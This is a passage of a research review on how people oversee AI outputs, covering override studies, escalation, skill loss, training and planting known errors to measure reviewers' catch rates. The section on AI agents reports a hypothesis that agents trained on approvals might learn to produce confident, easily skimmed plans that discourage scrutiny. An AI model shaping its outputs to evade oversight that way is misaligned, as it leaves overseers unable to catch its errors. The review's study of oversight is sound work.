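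The experts often saw a problem without changing their ratings. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a seeded error and 17% where it was correct. They had scored the videos before seeing the AI's scores, so an expert who rejected a false score had no reason to change their own. In most jobs, though, the AI's output is the default, and a reviewer who notices a problem but does nothing lets the error through. A company that counts only changes would also miss many of its reviewers' objections, so reviewers need a way to record a doubt without rewriting the output.

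### Whether overrides improve decisions

A fault in a child-welfare system in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave researchers a rare chance to see how professionals respond to wrong outputs in real work. Call workers there decide whether to investigate reports of possible abuse or neglect. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for each family. Above a certain level of risk, it labelled the case a mandatory investigation, which workers could dismiss only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that some scores were wrong, partly because database searches had returned zeros instead of the real figures.

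De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores the workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low and about 30% of the rest. The extra investigations seem to have been justified, because after visiting, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

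Workers were less successful at rejecting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the cases the software labelled mandatory, and 57% of those it labelled wrongly. Some of those families may have needed investigating for other reasons.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think it helped that the workers could still find the correct information in the county's records and had learned to make these decisions before the software arrived. Newer workers might do worse. The study was retrospective, so it can't show which of these conditions mattered. A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the software would have calculated from the right data. The workers' skill at noticing faulty inputs doesn't mean they could predict harm better than the software when it was working properly.

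When the software works as intended, overrides have a much poorer record. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges in a US city who used an algorithm's recommendations when deciding whether to release or detain defendants before trial. According to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

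A judge who releases more people may simply tolerate more risk, which is a judgment in Frederickson's sense, not a mistake. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate. On average, the misconduct rate among released defendants was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

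Both groups had similar years of experience. The better judges paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as drug problems. The weaker ones reacted to events unrelated to the case. After they heard that another defendant had been arrested for a violent felony while on release, their release rate fell by up to about 12 percentage points in the following work periods. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in court decisions, reports that among 62 judges, those who did worse than the algorithm were more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, though having one does little to predict misconduct.

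*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) cites the Allegheny study but concludes from the wider evidence that people are generally bad at deciding when to override an algorithm. Overrides may work when the reviewer has relevant evidence that the AI lacked, which would help reconcile the Allegheny and bail results. The call workers could see records that the faulty software had misread, and the better judges used facts that the algorithm did not use. The doctor likewise knows about the vomiting and the ibuprofen. A reviewer who has only the AI's evidence and a feeling that the answer is wrong has much less reason to override it.

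### When the AI is better than the reviewer

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measuring differences in standard deviations so that tasks with different scoring could be compared. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54.

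Vaccaro and colleagues compare two tasks from the same research group. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. A likely explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at recognising when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

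Most of these systems were older than today's language models, as *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) found a similar pattern in *AutoAnalysis*, an update covering 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did 0.53 better than people alone, but 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The 0.35 comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. AI agents also did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the researchers audited only small samples of this work.

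Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the 2024 result is too pessimistic. They found that only 10 of its 74 studies gave participants feedback on whether their decisions had been right, so most participants had little chance to learn when to trust the AI. Human–AI combinations tended to slightly outperform the better of the two alone when participants got feedback (by 0.12) and slightly underperform it when they didn't (by 0.17), though neither figure was clearly different from zero. None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else could explain the difference.

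People can make a strong AI's results worse by ignoring its good advice. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which AI predictions did not improve radiologists' average performance because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Reviewers may not notice this under-reliance in themselves because it can feel like healthy scepticism.

Experts can also be wrong when they are sure that the AI has made a mistake. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics from specialists who had already solved them. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, got 49 right. The researchers had initially marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists, they found subtle errors in the specialists' own solutions, and the model's answer was right each time. In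 *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) also found faulty evaluations when experts re-graded physics benchmarks.

Similarly, all 12 experts in the EduPanel study accepted a biology video's explanation as essentially correct, but the AI detected an error in it. The video stated that cells copy their DNA during a stage called prophase I, but they do so before that stage.

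Suppose an AI gets 98% of calculations right and an expert gets 90% right, and their errors are unrelated and never produce the same wrong answer. In 1,000 calculations, they will disagree 118 times. The AI will be right in 98 of these cases, the expert in 18 and neither in two. An expert who always overrode the AI would therefore replace a right answer with a wrong one in 83% of disagreements. But if the threshold for accepting an answer is 90%, 83% is also too low to accept the AI's. The best response is to find out where the two calculations diverge, as the physicists did.

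A reviewer who can't do the AI's calculations may still be able to check the data and formulas used in them. In one of the physics problems, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took its starting data from a related paper, though the question specified different data. In another, two weaker models used formulas for five dimensions in a four-dimensional problem. Noticing that the data don't match the question takes far less skill than solving the problem.

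This suggests dividing the work. For example, the AI could calculate the dose while the doctor checks that the kidney test is recent and that the patient needs the drug. In *AutoAnalysis*, combinations of people and AI tended to do better when each handled different parts of a task, although the analysis can't show that the division was the cause. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020) considers another division, in which people accept an AI's confident answers and solve the remaining problems themselves. They may do better with an AI that is less accurate overall if it is more reliable on the answers they accept.

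### When to escalate

Overriding the AI makes sense when the reviewer has strong evidence that the AI lacked, or when waiting would do more harm than a mistaken override. Escalating is better when the reviewer has a real doubt they can't settle, when the AI usually does better than the reviewer on such questions, or when the decision depends on a tradeoff that the reviewer has no authority to make. Escalating helps only if the next person can add something and respond in time.

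Breast screening shows both the benefits and the limits of escalation. In Britain, two people usually read each mammogram, and further readers settle disagreements through arbitration. Some centres arbitrate every case in which either reader wants to recall the woman for more tests. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, tested what would happen if an AI replaced the second reader. They used past mammograms from about 45,600 women whose later diagnoses were known, and 22 readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases that needed it.

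The pairs correctly overruled the AI in 2,307 of the 3,124 cases in which it recommended recalling a woman without cancer. They also overruled it in 93 cases in which the woman had cancer or developed it later. Most of these cancers had also been missed by the original readers and were found only between screenings or at the next one. At least one reader in the AI group had flagged about a third of such cancers before arbitration, but only 8% to 9% were still flagged afterward.

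The pairs spared about 25 women an unnecessary recall for every cancer they dismissed, so their overrides did more good than harm only if the programme considers dismissing a cancer less than 25 times as bad as an unnecessary recall. The real tradeoff is somewhat more favourable to the pairs, because the AI had often marked the wrong part of the breast and a recall might not have found the cancer. If recalls would have found only the 48 cancers that the AI had at least partly located, the pairs spared about 48 women an unnecessary recall for each findable cancer they dismissed.

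Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons why the pairs dismissed correct warnings. The AI didn't analyse earlier mammograms, and readers may have been reassured when they saw no change since the last one. The AI also marked more false locations in these cases, and readers may not have understood why it recommended a recall. A more senior reader looking at the same images can easily repeat the first reader's mistake. For an early cancer that is hard to see, a different kind of scan or an earlier follow-up might help more, and the researchers suggest testing both.

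Escalation also needs enough people to handle it. Using the AI cut total reading time by an estimated 40%, but arbitrations rose by 22% at one centre and by 142% at the other. If a hospital saved time on first readings but added none for arbitration, its senior staff could end up rushing their decisions. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that the formal power to veto a system isn't enough for meaningful control. Whoever receives an escalated case needs access to the evidence and enough time to use it.

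A reviewer can make escalation more useful by asking a precise question. If the request is only "Please check this dose," the next person may glance at the recommendation and agree. They are more likely to examine the point in doubt if the reviewer writes, "Her creatinine has gone from 0.8 to 1.5 since the test the system used. Is her kidney function stable enough for any dose?" It often helps to get their answer before showing them the AI's because they, like the reviewer, benefit from forming their own view first.

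The reviewer also has to decide what happens in the meantime. For the blood thinner, the doctor might hold the order, repeat the kidney test that afternoon and arrange to speak to a kidney specialist by the next morning. Without a deadline, holding the order could leave the patient untreated.

### What to record

A signature shows who made the decision, which may matter for legal responsibility, but a colleague can't tell from it whether the decision was sound. The table lists suggestions for what to write down instead.

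| Decision | When it fits | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The output is likely enough to be right, and no remaining doubt is worth the cost of settling | The version of the output, what the reviewer checked and against which sources, and what they didn't check |
| Correct | The error affects one part, and the reviewer can fix everything that depends on it | The original and new wording, the source for the change and which conclusions the reviewer rechecked |
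| Reject | The main conclusion is wrong, or the output answers the wrong question | The evidence against it, whether the AI had that evidence and what replaced the output |
| Escalate | Someone else could settle a doubt that matters, in time to act on the answer | The exact question, the evidence on each side, who will decide and by when, and what happens until then |

It is easy to misjudge whether to correct an AI output or reject it. If a summary misspells a drug's name, the doctor can fix the name and keep the rest. But if a recommendation used a kidney function of 52 and the new result is 28, changing the number in the text would leave the standard dose in place, even though the dose depended on that number. The doctor should reject the recommendation and start again from the new result. One error may also be a sign of others. If the system missed a test from another clinic, it may have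 missed that clinic's prescriptions too.

When reviewers override the AI, the most useful thing they can record is whether they had evidence it lacked. An entry like "new creatinine result from another clinic, not in the system's data" would help the hospital discover that its software isn't receiving all the tests, while "disagree with dose" would not. Recording this would also let the hospital compare overrides based on new evidence with those based on a feeling. The Allegheny and bail studies suggest the two kinds will have very different success rates.

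Reviewers should also add the outcome once they know it, since Berger and colleagues' results suggest that people may learn from feedback when to trust an AI. But some outcomes never become known. If a judge detains a defendant whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have committed a crime. If the doctor prescribes a lower dose and the patient doesn't bleed, the standard dose might have been safe too. A reviewer who looks only at outcomes could therefore reject many good outputs without finding out. Asking a colleague to re-examine a sample of the rejected outputs, without showing them the first reviewer's decision, would reveal some of these mistakes.

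## Keeping reviewers able and willing to check

A doctor who checks an AI's first blood thinner recommendation thoroughly may only glance at its five hundredth. Checking can get worse because errors are so rare that looking for them feels pointless, because there is too much to check, or because the reviewer has lost the skill to recognise errors. All three causes let more errors through, so they are easy to confuse, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

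### Why checking declines

If a doctor reviews ten AI recommendations a day and 2% are wrong, a wrong one comes up about once a week. With a better system that is wrong only 0.1% of the time, one comes up about every 100 working days, and a doctor who catches 60% of errors will find one about every eight months. Skipping a check rarely has visible consequences, so reviewers can fall into a habit of skipping them, which researchers call learned carelessness. At an error rate of 2%, a doctor who checks nothing has an even chance of signing 34 recommendations in a row without letting an error through, and at 0.1% that number rises to nearly 700.

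Lijo's model showed that checking less can be reasonable when errors are rare and the stakes are low. But the habit becomes dangerous if it spreads to outputs where an error could kill someone, or if it continues after an update has made the system worse.

Reviewers with too much work spend less time on each check. Suppose a reviewer has four hours a day for 40 drafts, or six minutes each. With the values from Lijo's example, the reviewer finds 70% of the errors. If AI lets colleagues produce 120 drafts a day, the reviewer has two minutes for each and finds 33%. If 5% of drafts contain an error, the number missed rises from 0.6 a day to 4.0, nearly seven times as many from three times the drafts. Competing tasks have a similar effect. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found that complacency affects both experts and novices when they have several tasks at once, and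 that simple practice doesn't prevent it.

Reviewers can also lack the skill to check an output, even when they have enough time and motivation. A doctor who has let software choose doses for years may open the relevant kidney test result without realising that it rules out the standard dose.

Overloaded reviewers need fewer outputs to check and fewer interruptions, while bored reviewers need more to do, or at least more varied work. The table lists some possible ways to tell the two problems apart, though nobody has tested them as a diagnostic method.

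| Problem | Possible sign | What may help | What may make it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are too rare to keep people looking | Checks are short even on quiet days | Experience of real failures, more varied work | Long periods of only watching |
| There is too much to check | Checks are thorough on quiet days and short on busy ones | Fewer outputs per reviewer, no competing tasks | Extra forms and drills |
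| The reviewer lacks the skill | Long checks miss errors that a specialist finds | Practice with feedback, a more expert reviewer | Relying on extra time alone |

A reviewer can be overloaded and bored at once, for example when an AI agent requests approval hundreds of times a day and almost every request is harmless. Software could approve the harmless requests and send the reviewer only those that need judgment. This would help more than adding variety, which would increase the load, or cutting the reviewer's hours, which would leave the requests just as dull.

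### Slow review of documents

The pace of the work also affects how checking declines. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) compares time-critical monitoring with the review of nuclear safety documents, where a technical review may take months and a licensing decision years. In 2003, Patriot missile crews fired on two friendly aircraft that the system had classified as threats, killing three people. The crews had little time to verify the classification, and a later analysis also attributed the errors to training that had put too little emphasis on verification.

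A nuclear regulator has time to re-examine the evidence. Several people usually review a submission, and they have to justify their conclusions in writing. But Stein argues that slow review has its own risks. Reviewers may gradually treat the lack of an AI warning as evidence that nothing is wrong, and lose practice in the routine checks the AI now does. The written justification also stops being a safeguard if reviewers copy the AI's reasoning into it.

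Several layers of review protect less than they seem to if each reviewer assumes that somebody else has checked. If four reviewers working independently would each catch 60% of errors, only 2.6% of errors would get past all four. If the first reviewer still catches 60% but the other three trust the earlier checks and catch only 10% each, 29% get through. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

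Breaks every half hour might therefore help someone watching a screen, but they would do little for an engineer who has stopped opening the underlying calculations. Stein recommends naming the person responsible for each judgment and having a qualified reviewer assess safety-significant findings before seeing the AI's conclusion. Few nuclear regulators use AI in this way yet, so Stein relies mainly on evidence from other fields. The article is better read as a warning than as a report of what has happened.

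### Letting people experience failures in training

Telling people that a system makes mistakes is easy, but letting them experience a mistake seems to work better. Psychologists in Berlin tested this with a simulated spacecraft life support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could verify the diagnosis by opening readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

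In a 2008 experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, some participants saw a diagnostic aid give wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that it could fail. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. People who followed a wrong diagnosis in the test had tended to check less, so the training might also reduce these commission errors, but it couldn't be relied on to prevent them all.

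Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested a different kind of failure in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. They warned 24 engineering students, one of whom they later excluded, that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. In the test that followed, the aid missed two faults and then misdiagnosed another.

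| Error in the test | Only warned | Had experienced missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Overlooked the first fault without an alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault without an alarm | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

By the second missed alarm, the students who had only been warned were doing almost as well as the others, apparently because they had learned from the first one what they hadn't learned from the warning. But missed alarms didn't teach either group to doubt a diagnosis. If the same is true of doctors, training them only on wrong doses may not teach them to notice a missing warning, so a course should include examples of both.

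Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey's *Misuse of automation* reports a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. Half of them received a wrong diagnosis from the aid at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 4.5% of these students followed it, compared with 20.4% of those who had never seen it fail. In the groups that worked with the aid for two hours, students who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify its correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and didn't take significantly longer.

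Students who had seen 20 correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one were no more likely to follow it than students who had seen five. This doesn't support the idea that people grow steadily more careless with each correct answer, though a year of hospital work would involve far more than 20. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, five had opened all the readings that contradicted it. Four of those five seem not to have taken in what they saw, much like the medical students who opened the right drug reference and still prescribed the unsafe medicine.

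The 2010 review concluded that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias. The Berlin results fit this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since some people still made errors after experiencing a failure. The results also suggest that before doctors use a new system, a hospital should let them review real past errors, including ones they would probably have missed. The experiments lasted hours, so they don't show how often doctors would need to repeat this. A few vivid failures could also make people reject good advice, so the hospital should track false alarms too.

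### Warnings, responsibility and short lessons

*Check the box!* tested two simpler measures in a personnel-selection experiment. The participants, mostly students, used an AI dashboard to choose five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. The researchers planted three errors in the ratings for each job. Two applicants scored too high despite lacking an essential qualification, and one scored too low because the dashboard didn't recognise an academic title. One group read that similar systems make errors and that they should check all relevant information. Another read that data protection law made them responsible for the decision and that they would have to explain it afterwards. A control group read only how the dashboard worked.

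The researchers measured time, clicks and pages visited at three levels of detail, for a total of nine measures per job. For the first job, the warned group did significantly more on only one measure, visiting an average of 15.2 detailed profile pages compared with the control group's 8.3. For the second, it did more on three measures, all for transcripts of the applicants' conversations with a chatbot. But the planted errors were visible only in the profiles, so much of this extra checking could not have revealed them. The reminder of responsibility had no significant effect on checking.

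Neither message improved the choices. The warned group picked an average of 4.39 suitable applicants out of five for both jobs, while the control group picked 4.10 and 4.46. Everyone did well, so there was little room for improvement. But the warned group rated its own decisions higher (4.26 out of 5, compared with 3.72), so the warning may have made people more confident without making them more accurate. A warning that named the likely errors, such as unrecognised foreign qualifications, might have directed their effort better.

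Stein cites an older experiment in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors. The hiring study's researchers suggest that taking part in an experiment may already make people feel responsible, which would hide the effect of an extra reminder. They also cite evidence that holding people responsible for how they decide works better than holding them responsible for the outcome. An employer could therefore ask reviewers to show what they compared, rather than remind them that they will be blamed for mistakes.

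A short lesson can change what people say they would do. *Think First, Verify Always* (Aydin, 2025) randomly assigned 151 US adults to one of two three-minute lessons. One taught them to think independently before using AI and to check important information elsewhere, and the other covered passwords, backups and software updates. Both groups then answered 18 questions, for example about how to verify a suspicious message. The group taught to think and check scored 65.3% and the other group 57.4%, a difference of about one and a half questions, or 0.52 standard deviations, which researchers usually call a medium effect.

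Participants answered right after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show whether the effect lasts even a day. Scores differed significantly in only two of five areas, integrity and ethical responsibility, and answers to the ethical questions earned points for using the principles the lesson had taught. Most importantly, nobody had to find an error in an AI's work. Stein describes pilots who said they wouldn't shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but did so in a simulator. A three-minute lesson is short enough to be worth trying, but an organisation shouldn't count it as evidence that its staff can check AI work.

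### Whether people lose the skill to check

The best-known evidence of skill loss in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to highlight possible growths. Doctors then used the AI on some days and not on others. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the change, and in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without AI in the three months after it. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of those 648 patients.

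All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But this was an observational study with no group of doctors who never used AI, and there are several other possible explanations:

- The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been rushed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, raised this objection in comments published by the Science Media Centre (2025). The researchers had no data on how long each examination took.
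- Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't adjust for.
- The centre with the highest initial rate, 39.7%, had the largest fall, 12.1 percentage points. An unusually high rate tends to fall back towards the average even if nothing else changes.
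- About two thirds of the decline came from five doctors, the only women in the study, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate among the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. With only five women, the difference may have more to do with those individuals than with their sex.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In earlier randomised trials, AI raised detection by about eight percentage points. In the Polish centres, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, lower than their own rate without AI a few months earlier. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been more hurried or become less attentive in general. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another explanation, that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because using it had made the doctors in them worse at working without it.

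Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue against blaming the passage of time because the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. If so, the doctors are also unlikely to have forgotten how to recognise an adenoma. Attention can change much faster, and the researchers suggest that doctors may have become less motivated and less focused without AI. If that caused the decline, retraining would do little good, because the doctors could still recognise adenomas if they looked hard enough.

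*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) reports no such decline. One hospital installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and researchers followed detection from 2021 to 2023, comparing 4,712 patients matched on their characteristics. Doctors who had found many adenomas before the AI arrived kept their high detection rate when working without it, and those who had found fewer showed no significant change. This study was longer and larger than the Polish one, but it was also observational and covered a single hospital. Its findings conflict with the Polish results, but it is not a failed replication because the hospitals, doctors and methods were different. The two studies leave it uncertain whether AI makes colonoscopists worse at working without it.

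Using AI may do more harm to people who are still learning. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) describes a field experiment in which secondary school students with unrestricted access to AI solved more practice problems in mathematics but, when they lost access, scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version of the AI that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this drop. In randomised trials with 1,222 people, a single session of 10 to 15 minutes with AI reduced the number of problems participants solved without it immediately afterwards. These results suggest that a trainee who always starts from the AI's answer may never learn how to check it, though they can't show that an expert will forget how.

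### Testing what people can do without the tool

Doing worse without a tool doesn't show that using it has weakened a person's skill. An accountant works more slowly without a spreadsheet, even if their arithmetic is as good as ever. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) argues that showing harm requires a comparison with people who had a different history, such as practising without AI.

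*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) describes a test of this. It randomly assigns people to check claims with an AI that gives its answer first, with an AI that shows the evidence and asks for their judgment before giving its answer, or without AI. A fourth group does an unrelated task. After an interval such as one or two weeks, everyone checks new claims without AI, because they might remember the answers to the old ones.

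Trattner distinguishes tool-removal cost from the epistemic transfer effect. Tool-removal cost is how much better people currently do with the AI than without it. The epistemic transfer effect is how much better or worse people later do without AI than a comparison group that practised differently. In Trattner's invented example, people who practised with AI and people who practised without it both later get 70% of claims right on their own, while those who didn't practise get 60%. Having the AI available adds 20 percentage points, so the tool-removal cost is large even though practising with AI taught people as much as practising without it. Trattner calls this "verification on loan" because people keep the extra 20 points only while they have the tool.

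A hospital could run a similar test on doctors by giving them past cases with known errors. Comparing their scores with and without AI on a single day would show only how much worse they do when the tool is taken away. To find out whether using AI had weakened their skills, the hospital would need a comparable group of doctors who had kept practising without it. Even if the AI users scored lower than that group, they might not have got worse, because the others might have improved. The Polish study had no such group, so Trattner treats it as a reason for concern rather than proof. Trattner's protocol is a proposal and concerns online claims, so nobody yet knows what it would show about professional reviewers.

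### Whether overseeing AI agents wears people down

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the broadest version of the argument, that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent's user has to follow its plans, tool use and results over many steps while approving its actions. The user gets tired of approving and begins to skim. Over time, the user also practises the underlying work less and becomes worse at judging it. If developers train agents on users' approvals, the agents may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that discourage scrutiny further.

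Some parts of this argument have much stronger support than others. Many experiments have measured automation bias and anchoring, as earlier sections described. Randomised studies have also found that people can do worse without AI after using it, but these were mostly short studies of students. For agents, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on programmers' accounts of becoming bored or losing touch with the code. They also cite a study that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but brain connectivity doesn't measure how many errors someone catches. They present the training loop as a possibility and report no cases of it.

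The paper doesn't describe a study that tests the slogan directly. Such a study would measure how many of an agent's errors people catch, have some of them oversee agents for months, and then measure again. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) says that research on oversight is mostly controlled studies of artificial tasks or conceptual arguments, and its own study of software developers is exploratory. Overseeing AI is also different from using it. Somebody who spends the day looking for an agent's mistakes might get better at finding them, especially if they learn which ones they missed.

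Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, often in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect agents to be harder to oversee, but it doesn't show that overseers get worse. In the Berlin experiments, a single failure made people check more. If people neglect checking mainly because they have stopped expecting errors, the decline may be easier to reverse than the slogan suggests. It would take longer to teach skills that people have lost or never learned.

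### Working arrangements

Organisations can change how reviewers work without settling this dispute first. Stein and Mitchell and colleagues both propose many of the arrangements below, but neither tests them, and most of the support for them is indirect.

**Workload limits** have the clearest justification, because overloaded reviewers find fewer errors. The limit should depend on how hard the outputs are to check. A reviewer might be able to check 100 dose warnings in an hour but only two long analyses. A limit won't help reviewers who are careless even when their workload is light. In the prescribing experiment, too little effort seems to have been a bigger problem than overload.

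**Rotation** between tasks makes most sense for monitoring, where attention soon fades. Handing over a complicated case partway through can do harm, because the new reviewer has to learn the facts from scratch and may simply trust the previous reviewer's work, so it is better to rotate between cases. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task.

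**Practice without AI** is the obvious remedy for lost skill, but the colonoscopy studies don't show how much is enough. After the Polish centres introduced AI, their doctors still did 47% of examinations without it, but their detection rate in those examinations was lower than before. If that was skill loss, regular work without AI didn't prevent it. Perhaps practice helps only when people find out what they missed, and doctors who overlook an adenoma usually don't find out.

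Practising without AI on real patients can also be dangerous. Suppose doctors working alone choose the wrong dose for 100 of every 1,000 patients, while the AI and a reviewer together let through eight errors. If the hospital treats 50 patients without AI for practice, about five will get a wrong dose instead of fewer than one. Practising on past cases with known answers avoids this risk and lets doctors find out whether they were right. With current patients, doctors can practise by writing down their own answer before opening the AI's, so the patient still gets the AI's help. Stein adds that staff can work without AI only if the organisation keeps the data, older tools and written procedures they need.

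**Protected time** means hours that managers can't fill with other work. In the hiring experiment, people who spent longer on the applicants' profiles chose better applicants, with correlations between 0.28 and 0.43. This doesn't show that extra time would improve anyone's choices, because more careful people may have both spent longer and chosen better. Still, people need time to check, and Huang's model explains why workers who bear the burden of checking may rationally skip it. Protecting an hour for review doesn't remove that incentive if managers still judge staff by how many outputs they approve. Mitchell and colleagues recommend dropping such targets and not asking people to oversee outputs they benefit from approving.

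**Authority to stop work** matters when errors share a cause. If a laboratory starts reporting creatinine in different units, correcting one dose at a time leaves every other patient at risk, so a doctor who discovers the problem should be able to suspend the system for everyone. But suspending it whenever reviewers find two errors in a day would waste a lot of work, and people would soon ignore the rule. In a hospital that reviews 40 recommendations a day, where 2% are wrong and reviewers catch 60% of those, they will find two or more errors by chance on about one day in 12. It would be better to stop when two errors have the same cause, or after a single error if it could harm many patients.

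Reviewers also have to be willing to use this authority. In Allegheny County, call workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a mandatory investigation, and they went ahead with most of the investigations that the faulty software had wrongly labelled mandatory. The study didn't test the effect of the approval rule, but having to ask permission could well discourage people from objecting. Stein warns that formal rules won't be enough if reviewers who challenge the AI get a reputation for causing delays. A hospital could let any doctor suspend the system at once and require a manager's approval only to restart it.

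## Measuring whether the checking catches errors

A hospital that limits its doctors' workload and protects time for review still needs to find out whether the doctors catch the AI's wrong recommendations. It can't tell this from the figures it already has, such as how many outputs doctors sign and how often they override the AI.

The table shows two invented departments that each review 1,000 recommendations.

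| | Good AI, attentive reviewers | Poor AI, inattentive reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 |
| Wrong ones overridden | 18 | 11 |
| Right ones overridden | 2 | 9 |
| Total overrides | 20 | 20 |
| Escaped errors | 2 | 89 |

Both departments have an override rate of 2%, though one lets through more than 40 times as many errors as the other. A high override rate is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that the AI's advice is poor or that the doctors reject good advice. A sudden change in the rate is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show what has changed.

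*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 studies of how people use AI advice. Eight reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people changed their answer after seeing the AI's. Neither measure shows whether the advice was right. Sixteen reported the accuracy of the final decisions, which can rise with a better AI even if people check nothing. Twenty of the 22 studied novices, so there is little evidence of how even the better measures work with professionals.

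### Planting errors to see who finds them

Seeding known errors into the work directly measures how many the checkers catch. Airport security routinely does this with software that inserts images of guns, knives or explosives into X-rays of real passengers' bags. After the screener responds or misses the threat, the software displays a message that it was artificial, and the screener can then judge the real bag. The airport learns how many of these threats its screeners catch during ordinary work, and screeners who may never see a real bomb get practice and feedback.

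In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, the consultant Leigh Coney recommends that companies using AI do something similar. They would occasionally put errors into the AI's outputs, track whether reviewers notice and share the results anonymously with the team. Coney also suggests asking reviewers how confident they are before and after checking, since high confidence with low accuracy is a sign of complacency. The article doesn't report a test of either idea.

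If a hospital plants 50 wrong doses and its doctors object to 22, their catch rate is 44%. With so few errors, the true rate could be quite different. The Wilson method, which works well for small samples, gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed rate, n is the number of seeded errors and z is 1.96. For 22 out of 50, the interval runs from about 31% to 58%. If the doctors had caught 220 out of 500, it would run from 40% to 48%.

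Fifty seeded errors are too few to rank individual doctors. If one doctor catches 22 and another 28, the difference could easily be chance. If one in 50 recommendations is seeded with an error, a doctor who reviews ten a day would need about 250 working days to see 50 seeded errors. A department that reviews 40 a day would see that many in about three months, but its overall catch rate could hide a doctor who catches almost nothing.

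The catch rate also gives an estimate of how many real errors escape. Suppose the doctors find 11 real errors in 1,250 recommendations. If they catch 44% of real errors too, there were about 25 errors, and 14 of them reached patients. At the two ends of the interval, the number that escaped would be about eight or 24. The full uncertainty is wider, because the count of 11 is also subject to chance.

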